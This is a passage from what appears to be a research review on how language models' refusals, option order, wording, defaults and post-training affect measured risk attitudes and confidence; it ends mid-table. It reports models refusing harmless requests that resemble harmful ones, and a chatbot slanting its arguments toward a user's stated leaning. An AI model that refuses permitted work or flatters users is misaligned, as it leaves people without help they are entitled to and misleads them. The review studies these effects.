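For bets, the researchers replaced each refusal with the average amount the model bet when it did answer. Suppose a model refuses 90 times out of 100 and bets an average of $3 in the other ten replies. Replacing each refusal with a $3 bet gives the same average as dropping the refusals, but it shrinks the spread of the bets by about two-thirds, so the model appears much more consistent than its ten real answers suggest.

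Models that more often refused to describe their attitude to risk also bet less. With a $10 stake, 100 additional refusals were associated with a bet about $1.21 smaller, after controlling for whether the model mostly called itself risk-loving. Replacing refused bets with the average matters here, because recording them as zero could have produced this link automatically.

But the 2024 calculation used 3,000 replies from only 30 models. The 2025 version covers 50 models and accounts for similarities among models built on the same base model. In that version, a higher number of refusals predicted significantly less risk-taking in only one of four tasks, the stock fund. When the researchers used the ratio of refusals instead, the link was not significant in any task.

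Training can also change caution and refusal in different directions. In the 2025 Mistral experiment, the starting model refused to describe its attitude to risk in 11 of 100 replies. None of the four trained models refused, although all of them called themselves risk-averse.

In the comparison of five models, by contrast, Ouyang and colleagues found that some became more reluctant to give a specific answer after training. They raised the number of trials from 100 to 500 to make up for the missing replies, but nearly 15 percent of replies are still missing from the analysis of the $10 bet, which includes 2,131 of a possible 2,500.

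A missing answer can be mistaken for a cautious one. In another experiment, the Mistral models read transcripts of large companies' earnings calls and predicted how each company's capital spending would change, on a scale from −1 for a substantial decrease to 1 for a substantial increase. The average prediction fell from 0.124 for the starting model to 0.001 for the combined one, which Ouyang and colleagues interpret as excessive caution. But they gave a score of 0 both to "no change" and to a reply that the text contained no relevant information, so a model that had simply learned to say there was no information would have produced the same result.

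### Refusals of harmless work

Safety training teaches models to refuse by example, and they sometimes also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides the answers in safety-training data into a statement of refusal, such as an apology, and an explanation of why the request is a problem. Models trained only on the explanations refused fewer harmless requests, and this rarely made them less safe. The refusal statements therefore seem to cause some of the unnecessary refusals. A model might turn down an offer for the same reason if its wording resembles a request for help with gambling, even when the odds are good.

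Refusal also depends on a task's subject, which can have little to do with how hard the task is. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested models on harmless classification tasks while they answered as people from different social groups. Qwen1.5-32B refused 17.27 percent of requests to judge whether a text was offensive, 11.86 percent of requests to judge politeness, and only 0.15 percent of requests to judge whether one sentence followed from another.

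On a menu that mixed these tasks, the model would attempt fewer of those about offensive text, and a researcher who ignored refusals might conclude that those tasks were harder for it. Newer models do not always refuse less. Later Llama and Qwen models did, but Gemma 2 refused more than earlier Gemma models.

The models tested in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) already refused few of the harmless requests in the classic tests. On a harder set, OR-Bench-Hard, the provider's own filter blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4 percent of the prompts, and the model itself wrote a refusal on another 6.2 percent. Nearly three-quarters of Opus 5's apparent refusals on this set therefore came from separate software, and they are not evidence of how the model assesses its own abilities or of its attitude to risk.

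### Why refusal has to be its own outcome

Suppose a researcher offers a model 100 choices between a safe payment of 60 units and a task with a prize of 100. The model attempts the task 50 times, takes the safe payment 30 times and refuses 20 times. If the researcher drops the refusals, the attempt rate is 50 out of 80, or 62.5 percent. Replacing each refusal with the model's average attempt rate also gives 62.5 percent, but makes the figure appear to be based on 100 choices instead of 80.

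Both methods assume that the model would have treated the refused offers like the rest. Without that assumption, the researcher can only give bounds on the attempt rate, which is 50 percent if the model would have taken the safe payment in all 20 refused cases and 70 percent if it would have attempted every task. Making more offers of the same kind won't narrow this range as long as the model keeps refusing a fifth of them.

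The choice of method can move the switching point. Here is a menu with 100 offers at each safe payment:

| Safe payment | Attempts | Takes the payment | Refuses | Attempt rate without refusals | Lowest and highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62 | 18 | 20 | 77.5% | 62–82% |
| 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 62.5% | 50–70% |
| 70 | 36 | 44 | 20 | 45% | 36–56% |
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 25% | 20–40% |

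The switching point here is the first safe payment at which the model attempts half of the tasks or fewer. The same replies give a switching point of 70 if the researcher drops the refusals, 60 if every refusal counts as a safe choice, and 80 if every refusal counts as an attempt.

Bounds help estimate what the model would have chosen, but they don't explain why it refused. A refusal earns nothing, while the safe option pays 60 units even if the model succeeds at nothing. If the model values the payment and believes the offer, taking the 60 units is better than refusing both options, however low it estimates its chances and however risk-averse it is. In coding contracts and exams that pay nothing for declining, a refusal earns the same as a deliberate decision to decline, so this distinction disappears.

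The pattern of refusals can help explain them. In the table, the model refuses 20 offers at every safe payment, which suggests that its refusals don't depend on the size of the payment. If refusals rose from 5 at a safe payment of 50 to 40 at a safe payment of 80, some would probably be safe choices phrased as refusals, perhaps replies like "I'd rather not risk it" that never name an option. If refusals clustered on certain subjects, safety training would be a more likely cause.

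This only works if researchers count refusals correctly. They often take a shortcut and search for opening phrases such as "I'm sorry". *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that, on a set of prompts that included harmful and controversial requests, this method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8 percent, compared with 20.9 percent when a judge assessed the replies. The model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. For Opus 5, which tended to refuse in a more conversational way, the method found a rate of 7.0 percent, compared with the judge's 11.5 percent. When a model chooses from a menu, the first kind of error would count some of a hesitant model's attempts as refusals, and the second would count some real refusals as choices the model never made.

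## How far do choices follow the way the offer is presented?

A model can be offered a choice between 60 units for certain and 100 units if its code passes the tests. One version of the offer ends with "Fancy having a go?" and the other with "Or would you rather play it safe?" The task and the payments are identical. If the model attempts the task in one version and takes the certain payment in the other, its estimate of its chance of success can't explain both choices.

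One possible reason is that the model defers to the person, using the wording to guess what they want and choosing accordingly. Post-training could encourage this because it rewards answers that people like. In the two-player games in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024), the base version of Llama 3 8B mainly followed the order of the options, while the instruction-tuned version also followed the behavior the prompt favored.

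Other causes can produce the same shift. The model may favor an option because of its place in the list, which is called position bias. It may also favor the word "yes" or accept whatever is on offer. Or it may misunderstand the payments. For example, if the model is asked to "accept or decline" the task, it may treat declining as paying nothing when it pays 60. Swapping the order of the options would cancel out position bias but not deference, and stating the payments more clearly would fix only the misunderstanding.

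### Reading a model's scores as values

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports the most detailed test of how presentation affects economic choices. The test covered seven open models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each model chose between two investment portfolios, described by their expected annual return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. One might offer 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and the other 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20. The model had to answer A or B without reasoning first.

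Before producing each token (a word, part of a word or a symbol), a language model gives every possible token a score. If u is the score, the odds of answering A rather than B at the setting that Buchanan and Foster used are

P(A) / P(B) = exp(u_A − u_B).

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 1 for A means the model picks A about 73 percent of the time. Economists use the same formula for people, assuming that each person adds random noise to the value of every option and picks the highest total. They have to infer people's values from choices, whereas a researcher can read an open model's scores directly. Buchanan and Foster mostly estimated the proprietary models' scores from repeated answers.

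The formula is exact, but it applies to any token a model can produce, so it can't show that the scores measure how much the model values a portfolio. The score for "A" reflects everything that makes that letter likely, including its place at the top of the list. Whether the scores behave like values is an empirical matter, and Buchanan and Foster used six tests to check. Each is scored from 0 to 1:

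| Test | What a consistent chooser does | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers only with the listed options | 0.758 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | Favors a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Prefers X to Z if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z | 0.857 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 | 1.000 |
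| Reflexivity | Splits its choices evenly between two identical portfolios | 0.000 (three models) | 0.836 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly inferior third joins them | 0.122 (Gemma 4 31B) | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

The models ranked portfolios sensibly and rarely contradicted themselves. In the ranking tests, however, Buchanan and Foster showed every pair in both orders and averaged out the effect of position, so the high scores apply to the choices after that correction.

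The two weak results concern strength of preference. When the portfolios were identical, even Llama 3.1 8B chose one letter about 58 percent of the time, and several models chose one letter nearly every time. Adding an inferior portfolio also changed the odds between the original two. A score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and a score of 0.920 means they changed by about 17 percent. A fifteenfold change can reverse a mild preference, turning odds of 3 to 1 in favor of one portfolio into 5 to 1 in favor of the other, but it leaves a choice with odds of 1,000 to 1 almost certain, at about 65 to 1.

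### Why position matters most near the switching point

Buchanan and Foster argue that position bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the portfolios are identical, so the model ends up with the same thing either way. Their own appendix contradicts this. For the seven open models, they counted how often a model picked the same place in the list after the two portfolios had traded places:

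| Type of choice | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|
| One portfolio is better on both return and risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% |
| The two are about equally attractive to the model | 42% |

If a model values two portfolios about equally, an investor loses little when the model chooses between them by position. But these close choices matter most to a researcher looking for a switching point, because that is where the model finds the safe payment and the attempt equally attractive.

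The same thing would happen on a menu for a coding task. A model might estimate that it has a 64 percent chance of winning a prize of 100 units. Suppose the attempt's score exceeds the safe option's by 0.2 × (64 − S), where S is the safe payment, plus 1 if the attempt is listed first and minus 1 if it is listed second. At a safe payment of 30, the model attempts the task more than 99 percent of the time in either order. At a payment of 64, it attempts the task 73 percent of the time when the attempt is listed first and 27 percent when it is listed second. The switching point is 69 when the attempt is first and 59 when it is second, and their average is 64.

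The same position bias moves the switching point further when the model responds less to the payments. If each unit of payment changed the score by only 0.05, the switching point would move by 20 units in each direction instead of 5. The small models that Moon tested barely responded to the safe score for abstaining, so even a modest position bias could dominate their choices.

A reflexivity test, which offers a model identical options, can mislead. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.000 on reflexivity, but position decided only 4.4 percent of its choices between return and risk, the lowest share among the seven models, because its preferences about the portfolios were strong enough to outweigh the bias. Llama 3.1 8B had the best reflexivity score, yet position decided 14.4 percent of its choices.

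Averaging results from the two option orders cancels position bias only if the bias is equally strong in both. Applying a single correction to the whole menu is riskier because the bias can vary from row to row. Qwen 3 8B favored the first option on average in one sample of portfolio pairs and the second option in another. Researchers should therefore run every row in both orders.

### Changing the words around the numbers

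Aspects of presentation other than position also mattered. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment with the open models using two other prompts, a compact table and a version with neutral synonyms such as "select" for "choose". They kept the numbers describing the portfolios and the correction for position the same.

They summarized each model's attitude to risk with a number β, by assuming that the model values a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ at

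μ − β(μ² + σ²).

A higher β means stronger risk aversion. Every model had a positive β with the standard prompt, from about 0.003 to 0.011. Gemma 4 31B's β barely changed with the other prompts, staying between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 with the standard prompt to 0.0058 with the neutral synonyms and 0.0002 with the compact table.

This difference is large enough to reverse a choice. Under the formula, a chooser with a β above about 0.0046 prefers a portfolio returning 6 percent with a standard deviation of 10 to one returning 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30. By these estimates, Llama 3.1 8B would take the safer portfolio with the standard prompt and the riskier one with the compact table. A researcher who used only one prompt could easily mistake the effect of its wording for a stable attitude to risk.

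Further training reduced some of these effects. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two levels of risk aversion, penalizing it when its choices depended on position or on an inferior third option. Its reflexivity score rose from 0.836 to about 0.99 for both targets. Its score on independence of irrelevant alternatives rose from 0.920 to 0.948 for the nearly risk-neutral target but fell to 0.800 for the more risk-averse one. In earlier runs that concentrated on matching the target preference, the scores were only 0.355 and 0.587, so teaching a model what to prefer evidently doesn't make its choices independent of how options are presented.

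### From portfolios to the model's own performance

Like the gambles that Ouyang and colleagues used, these investments didn't depend on the model's own performance, so the results don't measure its self-assessment or its eagerness to attempt tasks. The models also answered with one letter and no reasoning, and the proprietary ones were not the strongest available in 2026.

The precautions apply here more readily than the numbers do. Any menu needs to be tested in both orders and several wordings, along with some choices that have an obvious answer, such as a safe payment larger than the prize. A researcher might also add "take neither" to give the model a clear way to refuse. That option pays nothing, so it is worse than the safe payment, and given the result for inferior options, adding it could change how often the model attempts the task. Running the menu with and without it would show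 whether it does.

A new test is needed to measure how much presentation affects choices when one option is a task. A model inclined to take on tasks may be drawn to the word "attempt" more than to "Portfolio B". Uncertainty about its chances of success could also make a model rely more on the wording.

### Yes, no, accept and decline

Many offers call for acceptance or refusal, and a model may also be biased toward accepting, whatever words it has to use. A "yes" to an offer to attempt a task could therefore reflect a preference for attempting the task, for the word "yes", for the answer that comes first, or for accepting over declining.

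Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities for ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The study asked the models about courses of action in 20 moral dilemmas, sometimes asking whether they approved of an action and sometimes whether they opposed it. Huang also switched the order of the answers and, in some versions, replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. In every version, a model with a settled view and no bias should approve of exactly the actions it does not oppose. Each bias has a value between −1 and 1, where 0 means no bias.

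Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an apparent bias of −0.91. About −0.70 of this came from favoring the word "no", and the other −0.21 from favoring the last answer. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased in the ordinary yes-or-no test, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 toward the affirmative answer (95 percent interval 0.27 to 0.58). Replacing "accept" and "decline" with A and B therefore might not remove the bias, because a model can still favor whichever letter means accepting.

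These were moral judgments with no payments, so the biases may not be the same size on a menu. But as with the portfolios, they were largest on dilemmas where the model had almost no preference and disappeared where it had a clear preference.

The direction of models' bias toward "yes" or "no" varies too much for a general correction. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found no general tendency to agree. In English, turning a neutral A-or-B classification question into a yes-or-no question increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no".

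Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, also found that models tend to answer "no" when they lack the knowledge to answer a question. If that habit extends to offers, a model would decline hard tasks partly because it doubts it can do them and partly because doubt makes it more likely to say "no" to any question. Reversing the question so that "no" means attempting the task can separate the two causes. When the offer is "Will you take the payment of 60 instead of attempting the task?", the habit pushes the model toward the attempt, while doubt about success still favors the payment.

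It is unclear how much of this comes from post-training. According to 404 Media, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) suggests that companies may introduce or strengthen the yes-no bias when they turn models into chatbots. Finished assistants differ widely, which shows that post-training doesn't produce one common bias.

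Letting a model reason first does not reliably remove the effects of presentation. In Huang's tests, reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias 0.70 closer to zero, but GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for the affirmative answer fell only from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest reasoning setting reported. When Buchanan and Foster let four small models reason, position bias grew in three and changed direction in the fourth.

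It worked better when Huang let models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify them. Two classifying models both identified a clear decision in 97.5 percent of about 23,000 answers, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. The decisions also agreed well with ratings that the answering models had given separately on numerical scales. On a menu, free-text answers would stop particular answer words and letters from influencing the choice, but any hint in the offer itself would remain.

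### Defaults that are worth following and defaults that aren't

A default is an option that applies unless the chooser changes it. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, measured how defaults affect models' choices in games with payoffs. In one game, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool, and each token is worth less the more the group takes. The researchers compared the probability that a model gave to an amount when it was already filled in and when it was not.

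Filling in a default amount raised the probability that models chose it by 42 to 70 percentage points, depending on one sentence in the prompt. The increase was largest with the wording "The system suggests" and smallest with "select whatever number you prefer". These figures are averages over seven models and six default amounts.

The default of 26 tokens is the most revealing, because no standard strategy for the game recommends it. These are the probabilities that four of the models gave to it:

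| Model | "Pre-selected for you" | "Pre-filled; you may keep it" | "Select whatever number you prefer" | "The system suggests" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If each of the other three players took 26 tokens, the game's payoff formula would make 7 the most profitable amount for the fourth. So even if a default of 26 seems to hint at what the others will do, that would not justify following it.

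Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than which model makes the choice. The table supports this for Qwen3.5-9B, but GPT-5.1 followed the default under every wording and Llama 3.3 70B never did. Defaults had less effect when the model could choose only 0, 15 or 30 tokens. A menu row has just two options, so defaults could have even less effect there.

Following a default can also be sensible. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had models choose among baskets of hidden prizes, with points deducted for looking inside. In half the games, the model could accept or decline a default basket, which was always the one with the most prizes. With this default, average earnings rose from about 161 to 175 points for people and from 163 to 180 for GPT-4o. Four of the eight models averaged exactly 179.54 points, the same as if they had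 accepted every default.

Cherep and colleagues call the models hypersensitive because the models responded to such nudges more than people did. But accepting this default was a good policy. We can't tell from the experiment whether a model inferred that the default was valuable or simply accepts whatever is already selected. If the researchers had picked the default at random and told the models so, habit would have been the only reason left to accept it.

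### When wording should change the choice

Wording often carries real information, so not every wording effect is a distortion. If a researcher says that most models fail a set of tasks, a sensible model should lower its estimate of its chance of success and accept a smaller safe payment.

How far the estimate should fall depends on how well the warning tracks difficulty. Imagine that half of all tasks are easy, with an 80 percent chance of success, and half are hard, with a 48 percent chance. Without a warning, the model's estimate is 64 percent. If 90 percent of hard tasks carry a warning and only 10 percent of easy ones do, a task with a warning has a 90 percent chance of being hard. The estimate should then be

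0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.512,

so the switching point should fall from 64 to about 51 at a prize of 100. If a coin toss decides which tasks carry the warning, and the model knows this, the switching point should stay at 64.

A change in wording therefore counts as a distortion only if it gives the model no information about difficulty or payment. This depends on what the model infers as well as what the researcher intends. A researcher may list the safe payment first for no reason, but the model may take the order as a sign that the payment is the sensible choice. Telling the model that the order, the default and the phrasing were chosen at random removes this reason for following them.

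A matched lottery provides a further check. If the odds are fixed at 64 percent and the model is told so, rewording the offer doesn't change the chance of winning. A shift in the lottery's switching point after rewording would be a distortion, unless the model misunderstood the offer or didn't believe it.

Some wording tells the model what to do instead of giving it information. The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, for example, included advice to decline when unsure. A model that follows this advice may be doing exactly what its users want, but its switching point then reflects its obedience as well as its estimate of how likely it is to succeed.

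### A user who hopes for one answer

The person making an offer may also reveal what they hope the model will choose. Evidence on this comes from a study of advice, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,500 people said which way they were leaning on economic and social decisions and then discussed them with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning than if it opposed it. A prompt that encouraged sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised the difference to 59 points.

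Even so, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot moved away from their initial leaning on average, apparently because it also gave them useful information. The experiment measured the chatbot's arguments and the people's choices, not what the chatbot itself would choose. A model that slants its arguments to suit a user might still bet according to the odds when it makes its own choices.

To test this on a menu, a researcher could tell the model in one version that the user hopes it will attempt the task, and in the other that the user hopes it will take the payment. The reason given for this hope must not hint at the task's difficulty, because a user who hopes the model will take the payment may know that the task is nearly impossible. A safer reason would be that the user is collecting examples of both choices and still needs one of the kind they hope for.

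### Pairs of offers with the same payments

The offers below all pay 60 units for certain or 100 if the code passes its tests. Within each pair, the difference in switching points measures one effect of presentation:

| One version | The other version | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|
| "Accept the task for 100 if the tests pass, or decline it and receive 60." | "Choose A, 100 if the tests pass, or B, 60 for certain." | The pull of accepting or declining |
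| The attempt comes first | The attempt comes second | Position bias |
| "The payment of 60 is already selected. You may change it." | "Neither option is selected. Choose one." | The pull of a default |
| The user hopes the model will attempt the task | The user hopes the model will take the payment | Deference to the user |

If A always comes first, the order test can't separate a preference for the first option from a preference for the letter A, so the letters have to be swapped independently of the order. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) also found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral choices. In the comparison of "accept or decline" with A or B, a third version should make the payment the thing to accept: "Accept 60, or decline it and attempt the task." A model that favors accepting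 will switch to the payment later when the task is the thing to accept and earlier when the payment is. In every version, the researcher should also ask the model what each choice pays, to rule out misunderstanding.

Combining the pairs shows how much each effect contributes. These are invented switching points for one model:

| | Attempt first | Attempt second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the task | 75 | 69 | 72 |
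| Accept the payment | 63 | 57 | 60 |
| Average | 69 | 63 | 66 |

Position moves the switching point by 3 units on either side of the average, and the tendency to accept moves it by 6. A researcher who compared only the switching points of 75 and 57 would find a gap of 18 but couldn't tell which effect caused it.

The average of 66 is free of both effects if they add together. It would still include any general leaning toward attempting the task, which raises the switching point in all four versions.

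## What does comparing a base model with its tuned version show?

Most of the tests of order and wording used finished assistants, so they don't show whether post-training caused the effects. A direct test is to give the same menu to a base model and to the assistant built from it. Both learned most of what they know from the same text, so if they choose differently, post-training is the likely reason.

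If the tuned version switches from attempting the task to taking the safe payment at a higher amount, it may be more confident, more willing to gamble or more eager to attempt tasks, but it may simply be better at coding. The comparison also assumes that both versions treat the offer as the same choice, which is far from certain because the base model only continues text.

### Risk attitudes before and after tuning

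*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compares base and tuned versions of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It first uses a 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance, in which riskier answers score more points. One question offers a game-show contestant a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50 percent chance of $5,000, a 25 percent chance of $10,000 or a 5 percent chance of $100,000. Some prompts were neutral, while others told the model to play a bold character, such as a venture capitalist, or a cautious one, such as a retiree on a fixed income.

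| Model | Neutral prompts | Bold prompts | Cautious prompts | Gap between bold and cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 27.76 | 31.16 | 21.36 | 9.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 25.64 | 42.15 | 14.69 | 27.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 26.92 | 38.16 | 17.92 | 20.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 22.72 | 44.60 | 15.92 | 28.68 |

With neutral prompts, the tuned versions scored only 2 to 4 points lower than the base models. Tuning had a much larger effect on how closely the models followed instructions. When told to be cautious, the tuned Llama scored close to the minimum of 13, choosing the safest answer to almost every question. A tuned model choosing from a menu of safe payments and tasks may likewise respond more to any hint about how it should behave.

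Wang, Li and Chen then gave the models two sets of 10,000 choices between lotteries, fitted several formulas from economics to the answers, and tested how well each formula predicted choices it had not been fitted to. When the two lotteries had different average payments, the best formula predicted 69.60 percent of the base Llama's choices and 93.88 percent of the tuned version's. When the averages were equal, the figures were 63.88 and 82.98 percent. Tuning apparently made Llama's choices more orderly as well as more responsive to instructions.

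The 93.88 percent comes from only one of seven formulas, known as Epstein–Zin utility. The other six predicted about 56 percent of the tuned Llama's choices. But with the fitted values, the successful formula is almost equivalent to a much simpler one. It values a lottery that pays x with probability q and y otherwise at

[q × x^(1−γ) + (1 − q) × y^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ)),

where a higher γ means stronger risk aversion. This ranks lotteries in the same order as ordinary power utility with the same γ, one of the formulas that did badly. The poor result for power utility therefore probably reflects a problem with the fitting. The fitted γ for the tuned Llama was 3.53, at which an even chance of 100 or 200 units is worth about 123 units. For the base Llama it was 0.91, but the 94 percent interval ran from almost 0, which is risk neutrality, to 1.94. Tuning may have made Llama more risk averse, but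 the base model's choices fit the formula too poorly to show by how much.

The evidence from Qwen is weaker. The best formula predicted 74.86 percent of the base model's choices and 82.72 percent of the tuned version's, but the other six formulas have identical results for both versions to two decimal places. Two separate sets of choices are very unlikely to match this closely, which suggests a copying error. When the average payments were equal, the best result was 68.56 percent for both versions. Not every kind of tuning made choices more predictable. A Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reached only 60.12 percent, less than the base Llama.

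Wang, Li and Chen also trained the models further on lottery choices that followed a chosen attitude to risk. This gives clearer evidence of cause, because the starting model and the training method stayed the same while the target attitude changed. With neutral prompts, the base Llama's survey score rose from 27.76 to 30.92 after training toward risk seeking and fell to about 26 after training toward risk aversion. By contrast, putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not bring the models' lottery choices closer to the target. Like the gambles and portfolios in the earlier studies, these survey and lottery questions can't show whether tuning made a model more likely to attempt tasks.

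### Sharper choices can look like eagerness

A tuned model may be more predictable than its base model without having different preferences. Models usually answer with some randomness. If a base model picks its preferred lottery 70 percent of the time, even a formula that describes its preferences perfectly will predict only 70 percent of its choices. Tuning could make the model pick the same favorites more consistently.

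On a menu, this change could easily pass for an attempt bias. Suppose both versions of a model switch at a safe payment of 64, but the tuned version responds ten times as strongly to differences in payment:

| Safe payment | Base model attempts | Tuned model attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | More than 99% |
| 64 | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | 31% | Less than 1% |

The full menu of safe payments shows that tuning hasn't moved the model's switching point. A researcher who offered only a payment of 50 would conclude that tuning had made the model eager to attempt the task, while one who offered only 80 would conclude that it had made the model cautious.

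### Calibration before and after tuning

Evidence about self-assessment comes mainly from research on calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites Kadavath et al. (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) as showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback can damage calibration by concentrating a model's probability on too few answers.

This early concern was about token probabilities, such as how likely a model is to produce "B" as its answer to a multiple-choice question, rather than stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured both for six open models and their tuned versions, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They tested the tuned versions with plain text, as for a base model, and again in the chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. Averaged over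 the six models, the calibration errors were:

| How confidence was measured | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of each option | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether an answer is correct | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

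Tuning damaged calibration on every measure, and most of the damage remained without the chat format. The damage varied widely between models. In the chat format, the token-probability error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

The base models' stated confidence was also inaccurate, even though their token probabilities were accurate. Part of the large error comes from the test, which required a separate confidence rating for each of the four options. A model that outputs 85 percent every time has an error of 0.60, because only one option in four is correct. Still, a base model's stated confidence is a poor guide to the probabilities it assigns to its answers.

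Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found another distortion: tuned models' stated confidence in an answer was on average 18 percentage points higher when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when the same answer appeared as the user's. This resembles people's preference for betting on themselves, but it affects the confidence report before any bet. It also makes tuned models harder to compare with a base model, which has no assistant turn to mark an answer as its own.

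### How much comes from the chat format

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of base and tuned models 22,267 factual questions that required written answers. They counted the wrong answers that models gave with near certainty, meaning an average token probability of at least 95 percent. The base models each made between 38 and 104 of these errors, and their tuned versions each made between 560 and 2,061.

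The tuned models also gave more correct answers with near certainty, so the counts alone don't show how unreliable that certainty became. For Qwen3-8B, 2.6 percent of the base model's near-certain answers were wrong, compared with 25.6 percent of the tuned model's. If the tuned model bet according to the probabilities it assigns to its answers, it would accept many bets that it should decline.

Judging by Huang and colleagues' counts, the chat format often seems to have contributed more to the increase than changes in the models did, although they attribute most of it to the models. In a separate experiment, the base version of Llama 3 8B made 18 near-certain errors. The tuned version made 108 with plain text and 637 in the chat format, so only 90 of the 619 extra errors, or 15 percent, appeared without the chat format. The share was 34 percent for Qwen3-8B and 51 percent for Mistral-7B.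 Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the reverse with multiple-choice questions, where the chat format added little. A researcher who gives a menu to a tuned model should therefore test it with and without the chat format.

Measuring the probability of each written answer can also make a base model look less confident than it is. The model might divide its probability between "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" even if it is sure who the person is. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) therefore measures calibration over meanings instead of exact wordings. By this measure, base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated in nearly all the tests where they answered directly. But on math problems they became underconfident when they reasoned first, so a base model isn't always a well-calibrated standard for judging its tuned version.

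### Why tuning can make models overconfident

A common form of preference training, direct preference optimization, shows how the damage could happen. The model sees a preferred and a rejected answer to the same request, and training increases the preferred answer's lead. If m is that lead, measured relative to the starting model, the loss that training tries to reduce is

ln(1 + e^(−m)).

The loss is about 0.69 when the lead is 0, 0.13 when it is 2 and 0.02 when it is 4. It never reaches zero, so training can always lower it by widening the lead, even when the model has no good reason to be more certain. Huang and colleagues limited the lead according to the model's uncertainty. When they trained Mistral-7B repeatedly on the same data, the limit reduced near-certain errors by up to 35.3 percent compared with the standard method.

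*BaseCal* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including forgetting and reward models that favor confident answers, a bias that Leng and colleagues demonstrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) traces the problem to developers who reward accuracy and don't measure calibration.

But tuning doesn't always harm calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), more training on example answers gave an already tuned Qwen3-4B an average calibration error of only 0.034, while reinforcement learning and preference training did worse. The examples covered the same seven kinds of task as the test and included practice in judging answers, so the model may be less well calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reduced the damage by training models to leave a little probability for words other than the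 one in the example.

The result can also depend on when training stops and how researchers measure confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 216 combinations of models, datasets and confidence measures before and after training on example answers. In a related test, a score for how well confidence separated good answers from bad ones fell by as much as 0.29 with one more pass through the training data.

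### Confidence before the work begins

Most calibration studies measure confidence in an answer that the model is giving or has already given. A menu needs the model's estimate before it starts. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, come closer to this by measuring how strongly a model favors a few possible first words before it reasons about a math problem. They started with one tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained three versions of it on the same mixture of problems. They then tested how well this early confidence distinguished problems the model solved from those it didn't, using AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

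| Version | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
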